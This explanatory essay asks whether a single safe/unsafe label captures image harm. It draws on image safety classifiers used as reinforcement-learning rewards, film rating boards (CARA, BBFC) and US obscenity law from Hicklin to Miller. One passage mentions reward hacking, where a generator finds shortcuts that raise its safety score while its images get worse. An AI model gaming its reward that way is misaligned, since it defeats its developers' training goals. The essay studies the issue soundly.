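# Can a single yes/no label capture whether an image is harmful? Evidence from film classification, obscenity law and image classifiers

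## What a binary harm label is and how it becomes a reward

A binary harm label marks an image as either safe or unsafe. Companies that collect, host or generate images rely on such labels because they handle far more images than people could review individually. Few people object to a frontal photograph of a nude adult printed in a medical textbook to teach anatomy or hung in a gallery, but nearly everyone would object to the same photograph in an advertisement aimed at children. The judgement changes with the context, which is everything beyond the pixels that bears on it, including the image's purpose, the surrounding work, the audience and the place of display. Software that receives only the image file has to give it the same label in all three cases.

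It is still unclear how much information a yes/no label loses. The question has become more urgent since developers began training image generators (models that produce images, usually from a text prompt) to do well on such labels.

### From image to score to label

A safety classifier is a model that takes an image and returns a score or label for harmful content. It usually produces a score between 0 and 1 first. Someone picks a threshold, and images that score above it count as unsafe.

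NudeNet is a free nudity detector that gives a confidence score for each body part it finds. For one picture, the *NudeNet* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists an exposed belly with a confidence of 0.851, a woman's face at 0.803, exposed breasts at 0.796 and 0.771, an armpit at 0.701 and exposed genitals at 0.680. Suppose a developer counts exposed breasts and genitals as unsafe and ignores the rest. The picture is then unsafe at a threshold of 0.6, the default in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026), but safe at 0.8. The label doesn't show which body parts the developer counted or how confident the detector had to be. An older NudeNet release on PyPI also offered a classifier that labelled images unsafe if they were sexually explicit and safe otherwise.

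Four classifiers recur in research on this subject:

- NudeNet finds faces and exposed or covered body parts. It has no categories for violence, hatred or anything else.
- Q16 flags images that might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built it on CLIP, a model that matches images with text.
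- LlavaGuard checks an image against nine categories, among them hate, violence, nudity, self-harm and animal cruelty. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *LlavaGuard*, trained it to return a rating, a category and a written reason.
- ShieldGemma 2 detects sexually explicit, violent or gory, and dangerous content. Google's ShieldGemma Team (2025), in *ShieldGemma 2*, describe it as a tool for both photographs and generated images.

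LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 are policy-conditioned classifiers, which means they read an image together with a policy, a written set of rules on which content is allowed in a given setting. ShieldGemma 2 is asked whether the image violates the policy and must begin its answer with Yes or No. Its score is essentially the probability of Yes divided by the combined probability of Yes and No, so a model that puts 0.3 on Yes and 0.1 on No gives 0.75. One further setting sharpens or flattens the score, and another pulls it towards one half. The ShieldGemma 2 team publish the score as well as the answer because users differ in how much risk they will tolerate.

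The labels that classifiers learn from also often start as ratings on a scale. To train Q16, Schramowski and colleagues used the Socio-Moral Image Database, a set of 2,941 pictures that 2,716 people had rated from morally bad to morally good. The 962 pictures with a mean rating below 2.5 became the inappropriate class, and the 712 with a mean above 3.5 became the counterexamples. The remaining 1,267, or 43 per cent, belonged to neither class. The best version of the classifier reached 96 per cent accuracy, but that figure covers only pictures whose mean rating leaned clearly one way. Schramowski and colleagues caution that "inappropriate" here may mostly reflect the people who assembled and rated the data, along with what CLIP had already learned.

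### Filtering, blocking and rewarding

Developers can use a harm label before training, during training, or after an image is generated. Before training, they can filter the data by running a classifier over it and removing what it flags. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes removing graphic sexual and violent material and images of some hate symbols from training data. After generation, developers can block an image before it reaches the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes both practices in a current product. The product's final check uses a model that reasons about the prompt and the content policy as well as the image, but the only possible outcomes are showing the image or blocking it.

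Both uses have drawbacks, according to *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026). Filtering is expensive at scale and hard to extend to new concepts. Blocking doesn't change the generator, so anyone with direct access to the model can bypass it. These drawbacks explain the interest in changing what the generator produces, and in the newest use of the label as a reward, which is a number that training pushes a model to make as large as possible.

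Training on a reward is called reinforcement learning. Many image generators start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture appears. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats those steps as a series of decisions that are scored only at the end. The generator makes a batch of images, a reward function scores each finished one, and an update makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. This cycle then repeats. The reward function can be almost anything that returns a number; the paper uses file size, predicted beauty, and how well a machine-written description of the image matches the prompt. It also considers a cruder scheme that uses a yes/no label as the training signal, in which images that score at or above a threshold go back into training with a weight of 1 and all others get a weight of 0.

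In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) count more than 200 papers since mid-2025 on a family of methods that generate several outputs from the same prompt and favour those that score above the group's average. In the standard version, the whole sequence of steps still receives a single score at the end. Liu, He and Li also warn of reward hacking, where a model finds shortcuts that raise the score while the pictures get worse.

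Researchers have built safety scores into these rewards in several ways. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses Q16's score to train a model that rewrites prompts. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) combines NudeNet with OpenAI's moderation service to train a small controller that steers an otherwise unchanged generator. Kumar and colleagues update the generator itself, but their reward comes from a direction in CLIP's representation of text rather than from a separate safe/unsafe classifier.

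Schramowski and colleagues designed Q16 to over-flag, so that a person documenting a dataset could go through the flagged images and decide what they were. When the score is used as a reward, it updates the model without anyone reviewing the images.

Most of these rewards use the classifier's graded score rather than the yes/no label produced by applying a threshold to it. The score preserves information about how strongly the classifier responds, but it adds no context. If the classifier sees only pixels, the textbook photograph and the advertisement still get the same score. This limit comes from the choice of classifier, since reinforcement learning allows a reward to depend on more than the image. Black and colleagues define their reward on the image and the prompt together, and a designer could add an audience or a policy.

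### The question, stated precisely

The single-label view treats the harm label y as a function of the image x alone, written y(x). On the rival view, the label also depends on the context c, the community g whose standards apply, and the time t, which gives y(x, c, g, t).

If y(x) is right, people in different countries, decades and settings should give the same image the same label, and any remaining disagreement should look like noise. If the rival view is right, changing c, g or t while holding the image fixed should flip some labels in a predictable direction. Disagreement supports the rival view only if it varies with c, g or t, since tired or careless raters disagree too. The answer will also be a matter of degree, because y(x) is a fine approximation if only one image in ten thousand flips and a poor one if a third do.

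Classifier research provides some evidence that an image's label can flip when the policy changes. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had annotators label 62 pairs of images under five policies. The share marked unsafe ranged from 0 per cent under the most permissive policy to 59 per cent under the strictest, and they conclude that "safety labels are not intrinsic to the image". The range is partly a result of the study's design, because they wrote the two extreme policies to be counterintuitive (the strictest forbids a picture of a kiss). It therefore shows how much labels can change with the policy, but is weak evidence of how much real communities differ.

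A less artificial case comes from the ShieldGemma Team, which took test images that other researchers had labelled using OpenAI's content policy and relabelled them under Google's. So few unsafe images remained in the violence and danger categories that the team switched to a different measure of performance for those two. Both policies came from large companies with ordinary commercial motives. Laws also differ between countries, and Helff and colleagues cite cannabis, which is legal in some and illegal in others, as a reason to build a classifier whose rules a user can change.

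A single label y(x) is defensible when the setting, community and date are fixed, because y(x, c, g, t) then depends on x alone. One product with one audience and one policy can therefore have a coherent single label. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *UnsafeBench*, whose images Google relabelled. They acknowledge that the definition of an unsafe image varies with cultural background, and they adopted OpenAI's policy for its image generator DALL·E to get a unified one. Problems arise when a label made for one setting is used in another, or stays in use after the rules have changed. OpenAI revised that policy in January 2024, though Qu and colleagues found its main categories still in place.

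### The case for a single label

The simplest argument for a binary label is that it is fast and cheap to produce. Qu and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4V, then a leading general-purpose model, took about 50 minutes and $20 to classify a thousand images. The smallest LlavaGuard model needs 0.075 seconds per image, or 75 seconds for a thousand. This difference determines what is feasible in reinforcement learning, where every sample needs a score. Han and Lee found even their pair of classifiers too slow to call at each step, so they trained a small network to imitate the combined score. But speed and low cost are stronger arguments for small models than for binary labels, since LlavaGuard can also return a category and a reason.

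Unlike moderators and large models, a fixed classifier also gives the same file the same score every time. When Qu and colleagues reworded their instructions to GPT-4V, its F1 score, which penalises both missed harm and false alarms, varied between 0.61 and 0.71.

A yes/no label is also easy to audit. OpenAI tested its image system with prompts written to provoke violations. For GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two new models it tested, 77.0 per cent of prompts led to a safe image, 21.9 per cent to a block, and 1.09 per cent to an unsafe image that would have reached the user. An outsider can compare these figures across releases much more easily than a thousand written opinions. OpenAI acknowledges that any mistakes in the automated labels would make the figures wrong too.

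The claim that most images are not borderline looks right for ordinary photographs. Schramowski and colleagues cite a check by the RedCaps team, who looked at 50,000 random images from their collection of 12 million and found one with nudity. Q16, set to over-flag, picked out about 40,000 of the 1.2 million images in ImageNet, a standard research collection, or roughly 3 per cent. But a safety reward is mostly applied to different images, because developers train with prompts that tend to produce sexual or violent pictures. Hard cases are presumably much more common among those.

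Finally, a binary label fits the decision a platform has to make, which is to show an image or withhold it, apart from intermediate measures such as blurring or an age gate. Helff and colleagues hold that two ratings generally suffice for documenting safety, even though their model can produce long explanations, but they used four grades for finer evaluation.

This last argument is sound, but it applies only to the decision whether to show an image in a particular place, which has two possible outcomes. A judgement about what the image depicts, how harmful it is, and to whom can take more than two values. A threshold converts that judgement into a decision.

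Suppose the score is the true probability that an image is harmful, and an operator thinks showing a harmful image is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Showing and blocking are then equally bad on average at a score of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so the operator should block anything above that. An operator who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should block anything above 0.5. The first operator would therefore block an image scoring 0.3 and the second would show it, even though they agree on how likely it is to be harmful.

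The nude photograph is harder because the chance of harm itself depends on the setting. If a medical library raises its NudeNet threshold to allow anatomical images, it will also allow pornography with the same score, because no threshold can separate the two. Similarly, if a developer uses one site's labels as a reward, the generator learns that site's trade-off between blocking harmless images and allowing harmful ones as if it were a property of the images, and applies it wherever people use the model.

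Film classification boards give films age ratings, and courts trying obscenity cases decide whether sexual material may be banned even for adults. Both are useful evidence because they have labelled this kind of material for over a century, sometimes judging the same work in different countries and decades, and have left a record of their rules, disputes and reversals. The analogy is weak in that boards and courts judge whole finished works slowly, with reasons and appeals, whereas a classifier scores a single image in a fraction of a second, with no appeal process while a generator is being trained.

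## How film boards reach a rating

The Classification and Rating Administration (CARA) has rated films in the United States since 1968. It is a division of the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade association of the large Hollywood studios. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), an independent regulator that began work in 1912, rates films in the UK. CARA's raters choose the rating they believe most American parents would choose, and the BBFC's officers choose an age category under guidelines based on public consultation. Neither board normally has to decide whether a film is harmful in general.

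CARA's stated purpose is to reflect "the current values of the majority of American parents". In the notation y(x, c, g, t), this purpose fixes the community g and the time t. The rating levels account for one part of the context c, the age of the audience.

### CARA's procedure

The Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) set out how a film gets its rating. They took effect in July 2020 and still seem to be in force. CARA's current advice to filmmakers, *Film Submissions for Ratings*, refers them to page 12 of the rating rules for appeals, and the 2020 edition covers appeals on that page. The association's *Advertising Administration Rules* (2025) are newer, but they cover only trailers, posters and other publicity.

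Every rater is a parent with no other tie to the entertainment industry. New raters must have a child between five and fifteen. They serve for up to seven years and leave once all their children have turned 21. At any time the board has eight to thirteen raters, according to Deseret News (2025). The procedure has six steps:

1. A group of raters, including at least one senior rater, watches the whole finished film.
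2. Each rater fills in a preliminary ballot with the rating he or she thinks is right.
3. The senior rater leads a discussion, and the group settles on a rating. The rules require the raters to "reach agreement", which in practice means a simple majority vote, according to CARA's *Resources & FAQs*.
4. Each rater fills in a final ballot, giving a rating and the content that in his or her view requires it.
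5. The chair or the senior rater works with the raters to write a descriptor, the short text beside the rating that names the content responsible for it.
6. The producer accepts the result, edits the film and resubmits it, or appeals. Producers outside the MPA can also release the film without a rating.

There are five ratings, in order of strictness. CARA's *Ratings Guide*, written for parents, describes what each one generally allows. Its limits on nudity are a good example:

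| Rating | Who may attend | Nudity generally allowed |
|---|---|---|
| G | Everyone | None |
| PG | Everyone, with parental guidance suggested | Brief and never sexual: bare backsides, classical art, breastfeeding, some documentary footage |
| PG-13 | Everyone, with a strong caution for under-13s | Brief or infrequent and generally not sexual: bare backsides or breasts |
| R | Under-17s only with a parent or adult guardian | Some full-frontal nudity, and nudity in sexual scenes |
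| NC-17 | Nobody aged 17 or under | Very graphic or explicit nudity |

The limits on nudity depend on how much the audience sees, whether the nudity is sexual, and whether it is part of an artwork or a documentary.

Choosing one of five ordered ratings is equivalent to answering four yes/no questions: whether the film goes beyond G, beyond PG, beyond PG-13 and beyond R. The scale therefore supplies a yes/no answer for each audience. A cinema deciding whether to admit a fifteen-year-old without an adult needs to know only whether the film goes beyond PG-13, while parents who allow their ten-year-old nothing above PG need to know only whether it goes beyond PG.

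The descriptor gives information that the rating doesn't. It covers only content strong enough to earn the rating, so a film rated R for "sexual content" may also contain violence, but only at PG-13 level or below. This is useful to a parent who worries more about violence than sex. Some of CARA's distinctions are very fine. Few parents are likely to realize that "strong bloody" violence is mostly both harsh and bloody, while "strong/bloody" violence is a mixture of harsh scenes and bloody ones.

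Neither the rating nor the descriptor shows how the raters voted. A film is rated PG-13 whether every rater chose that rating or only a bare majority did.

### The two-thirds exception

Most of CARA's criteria use words such as "brief", "some" and "generally". The rule on the harsher sexual swear words is much stricter because it relies on a count. One use as a plain expletive requires at least a PG-13. A second use, or a single use in a sexual sense, requires an R.

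The raters can still choose PG-13 if two-thirds of them vote for it in a special ballot. They must believe that most American parents would find PG-13 appropriate because of how or in what context the characters use the words, or because the words are inconspicuous. The *Ratings Guide* tells parents that the F-word may occur once in a PG-13 film and, in unusual cases, two or three times.

Software could count the words in a transcript, but it would need some understanding of the scene to apply the exception. CARA bases the rating on the count by default and requires broad agreement to depart from it. This makes ratings more predictable than judging each film afresh, while still allowing exceptions when the count would give the wrong rating.

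The default may not match what parents want. In CARA's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026), a survey of 1,502 parents, 43 per cent thought PG-13 appropriate for a film containing the F-word, while 94 per cent thought R appropriate. The question didn't specify how often the word occurred, so some parents may have imagined more than one use. Still, CARA tries to follow the majority, and the survey provides little evidence that most parents support even the single use the rule allows.

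### Editing a film to get a rating

A producer who wants a less restrictive rating can cut the film and resubmit it. The board may watch several versions before it certifies a rating, and the chair can space out the viewings so that raters don't become desensitised. CARA charges nothing extra for resubmitted edits. The senior rater explains which scenes to resubmit and advises on how to reach the target rating. A separate filmmaker liaison can give advice as early as the script stage but can't guarantee the rating.

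Producers therefore have some control over their films' ratings. If a studio wants a PG-13 and gets an R, it can shorten or remove the scenes responsible until the raters give the film a PG-13. That rating applies only to the version the board rated, and every copy shown must be identical to it. If one version is already in cinemas, a cut with a different rating normally cannot be shown until the first has been withdrawn for 90 days.

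Film classification comes closest to using a label as a reward when a producer changes a film in response to its rating. But the differences are considerable. The producer learns why the film got its rating, people watch the new footage, and the process takes a few rounds rather than thousands. The producer also wants the film to make sense and sell tickets, which limits how much they will cut to get a particular rating.

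### Appeals

Appeals go to a separate board, made up mostly of representatives of film companies and cinema owners, along with a few outsiders who know what parents generally accept. Its members watch the same version of the film, hear up to fifteen minutes from each side, followed by ten-minute replies, and then vote in secret. They may vote against a rating only if they consider it "clearly erroneous", meaning clearly inconsistent with the standards for that rating, and overturning a rating takes two-thirds of the votes. The producer can ask only for the next less restrictive rating.

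In April 2023, the appeals board changed the rating of Wes Anderson's *Asteroid City* from R to PG-13. The raters had given the film an R for "brief graphic nudity", and the new rating was for brief graphic nudity, smoking and some suggestive material (CARA, 2023). The film itself had not changed. At least two-thirds of the voters thought an R was clearly wrong for content that the raters had thought required one. The current *Ratings Guide* reserves the word "graphic" for nudity at R or NC-17, apart from some artwork, so the PG-13 descriptor also seems inconsistent with CARA's own terminology.

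Brandon Cronenberg's *Infinity Pool* lost its appeal against an NC-17 rating for graphic violence and sexual content in October 2022, when the vote ended in a tie, according to CARA (2022). The rating stood because overturning it required a two-thirds vote. Members can vote to overturn a rating only if they find it clearly wrong, so half of the voters must have thought this one was. Such a vote can matter a great deal because most American cinemas refuse to show NC-17 films, according to the Wikipedia article *Motion Picture Association film rating system*.

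CARA rates roughly 500 to 600 films a year and usually gets fewer than five appeals. The announcements CARA lists from 2020 to 2024 cover five appeals. Only the appeal for *Asteroid City* succeeded, and one of the other four failed by a unanimous vote. The small number of appeals is weak evidence that producers agree with their ratings, because they can resubmit an edited film for free. An appeal costs a tenth of the original fee, or $2,700 for a film that cost more than $75 million to make, and needs a two-thirds majority to succeed.

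### How the BBFC weighs context and tone

The BBFC's main categories are U, PG, 12A (12 on disc), 15 and 18. Another category, R18, covers explicit pornography for licensed sex shops and cinemas. Of the 1,315 feature films the BBFC classified for cinemas in 2025, 45 per cent got a 15, 35 per cent a 12A and 4 per cent an 18.

The board's compliance officers look at separate issues such as violence, sex, nudity, language, drugs, discrimination, and threat and horror. The guidelines set limits on each issue at each age rating. The officers also consider context (such as the setting, genre and purpose of the work), theme, tone and impact, which can make the same content more or less acceptable. Some limits already include a judgement about context. At U, for example, discriminatory language is unlikely to be acceptable unless the film clearly presents it as wrong.

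In the minutes of the BBFC's *Meeting of the Statutory Classifiers* (2024), held on 7 March, senior figures at the board discuss two difficult scenes. In one, from the thriller *Saltburn*, a student undresses and rubs himself against the soil of a new grave. The classifiers found the scene long and potentially disturbing, though it contained relatively little nudity or sexual detail. They placed the film on the borderline between 15 and 18, but thought its darkly comic tone justified the 15.

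The other scene came from *The Rev*, a documentary about a Welsh vicar convicted of mutilating corpses. It includes a close-up of what appears to be a real severed penis. The classifiers found the image unusually graphic for a 15 rating but accepted it because it was brief and the film was a true-crime documentary.

An image classifier would probably find the scene from *The Rev* much easier to flag than the one from *Saltburn*. A still from *Saltburn* might show little more than a naked man lying on soil, but the scene is disturbing in large part because it is long and the soil covers a grave. In *The Rev*, the surrounding film makes the image less shocking and more acceptable than it is as a single frame.

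The minutes are short summaries, however, and don't record any disagreement. "Darkly comic" is a judgement another panel might not share, and a borderline film could easily have received a different rating. The discussion also took place under the BBFC's previous guidelines. The current ones, which followed a consultation with 12,000 people, came into force on 1 May 2024, according to the BBFC's *Our new Classification Guidelines*.

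### Cuts and refusals

CARA will rate any film, but the BBFC can refuse to classify one, though it usually considers cuts first. A distributor may choose to cut a film to get a lower category, as American producers do. The BBFC can also require cuts before it gives a film any category, if the material breaks the criminal law or poses a serious risk of harm even with an adult audience. If cuts can't solve the problem, the board refuses to classify the work. For discs, a refusal amounts to a ban, because a 1984 law made BBFC classification compulsory for physical video. For cinemas, the local councils that license them have the final say over what they show.

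Refusal is the BBFC's only true yes/no decision about a whole work, and it applies to material that doesn't fit even the adult categories. Until recently, the effect of refusal depended heavily on how people obtained the material. In March 2024 the BBFC was briefing a government review of pornography on violent and abusive material that was available online but that the board would refuse to classify for offline release. The government has since committed to aligning the online and offline rules. The rules differed because of the law's reach, so the difference shouldn't count as evidence that anyone thought the material less harmful online.

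CARA staff approve or reject every trailer, poster and billboard for the films CARA rates, but each approval applies to a particular placement. A red-band trailer may run only before an R or NC-17 film. For posters at bus shelters and on billboards, staff consider the location and who is likely to pass it. The same poster can therefore be acceptable in one place and unacceptable in another, so CARA's yes/no label applies to the image and its setting together.

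### Self-rating and the BBFC's AI tools

The BBFC no longer rates everything that carries its symbols. Under a partnership that reached its fifth anniversary in 2025, Netflix rates its own UK catalogue according to the BBFC's guidelines. Prime Video moved to a similar arrangement in July 2025 after a year-long pilot. The BBFC trains Prime Video's staff and audits their decisions. In the BBFC's own research, 77 per cent of parents reported more confidence in Netflix's ratings because the ratings were based on BBFC standards. That figure doesn't measure how often Netflix's staff and the BBFC's officers would choose the same rating.

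The BBFC first used its own AI tool for the UK launch of HBO Max in March 2026. The tool produces detailed notes on issues in a film or programme, such as violence, nudity or language, for a person to review. Compliance officers still decide the age rating and write the content advice. The trade magazine Broadcast reports that the BBFC tested the tool against its key content issues before using it.

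The board classified the whole catalogue in six months and estimates that the job would have taken about 1,570 officer working days without the tool, or roughly seven years of work for one person. Comparing calendar time with labour doesn't establish how much work the tool saved, because a dozen or so officers working full time could also have finished in about six months.

Another BBFC tool, Mira, records the strength, severity and timing of each issue. The BBFC received a government grant of £988,856 to turn the prototype into a usable product by September 2026. It describes Mira's output as "territory-agnostic", meaning it isn't tied to one country's rules. A third project, CLEARD, produces age ratings for particular countries. The BBFC began piloting it with streaming content in 2025 (BBFC, 2025).

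When a description of the content is kept separate from the rating, an officer can start from the same notes and apply different limits if the rules change or the film moves to another country. With only a safe/unsafe label, someone would have to go back to the film. But the notes can't be completely neutral, because severity is a judgement, and people in different countries may judge it differently.

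### The dispute over PG-13 on Instagram

On 14 October 2025, Meta announced that Instagram's accounts for teenagers would show content "guided by" the PG-13 rating. The MPA's chairman, Charles Rivkin, objected the same day, and two weeks later the association sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter.

The MPA's argument was mainly about procedure. Parents watch an entire film before they give it a PG-13, whereas Meta seemed to rely heavily on AI or other automated tools (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of 'PG-13 ratings'*). The MPA called Meta's claim misleading and feared that it would erode trust in film ratings. Meta replied that it wanted to explain its rules by comparing them with a standard parents already knew, and that it had never meant to suggest that the MPA was a partner or had rated anything on Instagram.

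In December Meta changed its wording to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+". Meta and the Motion Picture Association (MPA) settled on 31 March 2026, on terms set out in the MPA's *Meta Agrees to MPA's Limits on "PG-13" References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026). Meta agreed to use the term PG-13 much less and to add a disclaimer that its moderation systems "are not the same as a movie ratings board". It did not have to change its content policies, which it says it had reviewed against the film criteria and feedback from parents.

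PG-13 is a registered trademark, so the MPA had reason to defend it however well Meta's filters worked. The settlement does not show how often those filters would agree with CARA's raters. Meta had a reasonable case that many of the published criteria, such as the limits on sexual nudity or graphic injury, can apply to a single post.

Other criteria depend on the whole film, though. A limit of one strong expletive in two hours has no obvious equivalent in a feed of several hundred posts by different people. If Instagram allowed one expletive per post, a teenager could see hundreds in an evening. If it allowed one per evening, whether a post was acceptable would depend on what the teenager had already seen. Criteria such as "brief" or "infrequent" nudity raise the same problem.

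### Secrecy, inconsistency and what parents think

CARA names its chair and senior raters but keeps the other raters' identities secret to protect them from outside pressure. It also keeps their ballots confidential, and the press can't attend appeal hearings. NBC DFW described the raters as a "secretive panel". The *Ratings Guide*, which the MPA introduced online in late 2025, partly addressed this secrecy. Deseret News reported that Scott Young, who spent more than 30 years on the board, called it the most information the association had ever given out. Parents can now read the criteria in detail, but outsiders still can't check how the raters applied them to a particular film or how often they disagreed.

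Critics also complain that ratings are inconsistent. Looper's *Toy Story 5 Proves One MPA Rating Is Dead* points out that the first four films were rated G but the fifth was rated PG for "some thematic elements and rude humor," and argues that "thematic elements" could describe any of the films. The writer hadn't seen the new film, so the argument counts more against the descriptor than against the rating.

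Most parents appear satisfied with CARA's ratings. In an online survey that PSB Insights ran for CARA in November 2025, 83 per cent of parents of children aged 5 to 16 agreed that the ratings are accurate, including 47 per cent who agreed only somewhat. When asked about films they had seen in the past year, 85 per cent said the ratings had been appropriate. The other 15 per cent objected to the ratings of about one film in five, or about 3 per cent of all films seen if they watch as many films as other parents do. Of the parents who objected, 72 per cent gave reasons for thinking a rating too soft and 12 per cent gave reasons for thinking one too harsh.

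CARA commissioned the survey and has an interest in good results. Most parents also know a film's rating before they see it, which may influence whether they think the rating is accurate. A better test would have parents rate films without knowing CARA's rating.

One part of the survey comes closer to this by having each parent rate 16 imaginary films from written descriptions. The scale ran from 1 to 100, with PG-13 covering 37 to 63. A film with no nudity or other sensitive content averaged 33, which is a PG. With no other sensitive content, the average rose to 39 for a nude painting or sculpture, 46 for a bare backside and 52 for briefly exposed breasts. The average rating for nude artwork was therefore a PG-13, although CARA's guide allows classical nudes at PG. But when PSB asked separately which types of content were suitable for a PG-13, 69 per cent of parents said that brief nudity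 was not. The same parents evidently answered differently depending on how the question was asked, even about much the same content.

Genre made no difference to the predicted ratings for PG and PG-13 content. Parents were no more lenient towards a documentary or a comedy than towards an action film, which is evidence against the idea that context always matters. But a genre named at the top of a written description gives little context, and it can't convey the tone that the BBFC's classifiers found in *Saltburn*.

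Location also mattered little. Across nine regions of the United States, the share of parents who called the ratings accurate ranged only from 82 to 85 per cent. The share who were very or extremely concerned about sexual content, averaged over several types, ranged from 56 to 61 per cent. Parents within each region therefore differed much more than the regions did. A national rating seems to lose little by ignoring where American parents live, at least at a single point in time.

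## Obscenity trials as an attempt at a yes/no test

Film boards can place a difficult film on a scale, but a court has to decide whether material is obscene or not. Obscene material can be banned even for adults, and people have gone to prison for selling it. Judges have tried for more than 150 years to write a test that gives a clear answer. The tests changed as new cases exposed their faults, and many of the changes made the answer depend on something beyond the passage or picture itself, such as the surrounding work, the audience, the local community or the date.

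### Hicklin and Roth

The English case *Regina v. Hicklin* (1868) concerned a pamphlet that attacked Catholic confession and quoted sexual questions priests supposedly asked women. The seller wanted to discredit the Church, but the court held that his motive made no difference. It asked whether the material tended "to deprave and corrupt those whose minds are open to such immoral influences" (quoted in Teaching American History's abridged edition of a later case, *Miller v. California*). Some American courts adopted this test, which allowed a prosecutor to pick out one passage and ask what it might do to the most impressionable reader.

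The main fault of the Hicklin test was that it restricted everyone to what was considered safe for the most impressionable reader. In 1913 the federal judge Learned Hand suggested that "obscene" should instead mark "the present critical point in the compromise between candor and shame". He expected that point to move over time. Early in 1957 the Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law that kept books from adults if the books might corrupt young people.

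Four months later, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Hicklin altogether in *Roth v. United States* (1957), in a majority opinion by Justice William Brennan. A jury had convicted Samuel Roth, a New York bookseller, of mailing obscene advertisements and an obscene book. The Court upheld the conviction, ruling that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, doesn't cover obscenity. Under the new test, material was obscene if the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the dominant theme of the material as a whole appealed to prurient interest. Community standards are what people in a given place and time accept. State laws of the period defined prurient interest as a shameful or morbid interest in nudity, sex or excretion.

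Under Roth, the verdict y(x, c, g, t) depended on the surrounding work, which is part of the context c, and on the community g and the time t.

Defence lawyers objected that words such as "obscene" and "indecent" don't mean the same thing to all people at all times. The Court accepted that the words were imprecise, but held that a criminal law only has to give a reasonably clear warning and that some marginal cases don't make it invalid. The justices had agreed on the test without applying it to Roth's books, and Brennan later admitted that the agreement was short-lived.

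### "I know it when I see it"

Ohio courts fined Nico Jacobellis, a cinema manager in Cleveland Heights, $2,500 for possessing and showing Louis Malle's film *The Lovers*, in which a bored wife leaves her family for a young archaeologist. The state based its objections almost entirely on one love scene in the last reel. The film had played in about 100 of the larger American cities, including Columbus and Toledo, Ohio. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three in *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), but no opinion had the support of more than two justices.

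Justice Potter Stewart thought governments could ban only hard-core pornography, but he doubted that he could ever define it intelligibly. "But I know it when I see it," he wrote, and he concluded that *The Lovers* was not hard-core pornography. A person can label material consistently without being able to state a rule, and so can a classifier that has learned from examples. But Stewart's method gave a cinema manager no way to work out beforehand whether a film could be banned. Chief Justice Earl Warren also doubted that anyone could define hard-core pornography more clearly than obscenity.

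The justices disagreed about which community "community standards" meant. Brennan wanted a national standard, because a conviction in one town would frighten distributors away from other towns where the film might be acceptable. Warren, who dissented, thought nobody could prove what a national standard was. He preferred local standards and accepted that the same material might then be obscene in one community and not in another.

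Warren also wanted courts to consider how people used the material. His example was a technical or legal treatise on pornography, which might be inoffensive in most circumstances but extremely obscene if someone sold or displayed it to children.

Two years later the Court considered *Fanny Hill*, an eighteenth-century erotic novel that the Massachusetts courts had found obscene. In *Memoirs v. Massachusetts* (1966), Brennan wrote for three justices that a work is obscene only if it appeals mainly to prurient interest, is patently offensive by community standards, and is utterly without redeeming social value. The Massachusetts court had thought a modest amount of social value wasn't enough to protect the book. Brennan disagreed, writing that its social value "can neither be weighed against nor canceled by its prurient appeal", in a passage quoted by the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund. Under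 his test, even a small amount of social value protected a very explicit book.

The protection could still depend on how a publisher sold the book. The U.S. Supreme Court added that if someone marketed *Fanny Hill* purely for its prurient appeal, a court in a different case might find that publication unprotected. On the same day, the justices upheld the conviction of another publisher, Ralph Ginzburg, largely because of how he had advertised his publications.

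### Verdicts without a shared reason

By 1967 the nine justices held six different views about what a government could ban. Brennan later described them in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton* (1973):

| Justices | What a government could ban as obscene |
|---|---|
| Black, Douglas | Nothing |
| Stewart | Hard-core pornography |
| Harlan | Hard-core pornography under federal law; under state law, anything a state court reasonably found fundamentally offensive in its treatment of sex |
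| Brennan, Warren, Fortas | Material that met all three *Memoirs* conditions |
| Clark | Prurient and patently offensive material, with social importance considered only alongside those two questions |
| White | Material whose main theme appealed to prurient interest and went beyond customary limits of candour |

In *Redrup v. New York* (1967), the Supreme Court began deciding obscenity cases without agreeing on a definition of obscenity. Each justice applied his own test, and if at least five thought the material was not obscene, the Court reversed the conviction. It decided at least 31 cases this way.

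Suppose a magazine is prurient and offensive but has a trace of social value and stops short of hard-core pornography. Black and Douglas would protect it because they would protect everything. Stewart would protect it because it isn't hard-core, and Brennan, Warren and Fortas would protect it because it has some social value. At least six justices would choose the same label, but for three different reasons. A bookseller who saw only the result couldn't tell which feature had led the justices to protect the magazine. If the next issue had no social value, Brennan, Warren and Fortas would no longer protect it, and the seller could be convicted.

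Brennan thought these reversals settled the dispute between the parties but gave almost no guidance to anyone else. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who disagreed with him about most of obscenity law, complained that the practice had turned the Court into an unreviewable board of censorship for all fifty states. Training data provides similarly little guidance when several people label images under different rules and record only "safe" or "unsafe".

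### The Miller test

Marvin Miller advertised illustrated sex books by mass mailing. One envelope, containing five brochures, went to a restaurant in Newport Beach, California, where the manager and his mother opened it and complained to the police. Miller's appeal gave the Court a chance to settle on one test. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973), five justices agreed that a work is obscene only if all three of these conditions hold:

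1. By contemporary community standards, the average person would find that the work, as a whole, appeals to prurient interest.
2. It shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and state law specifically defines that conduct.
3. As a whole, it has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

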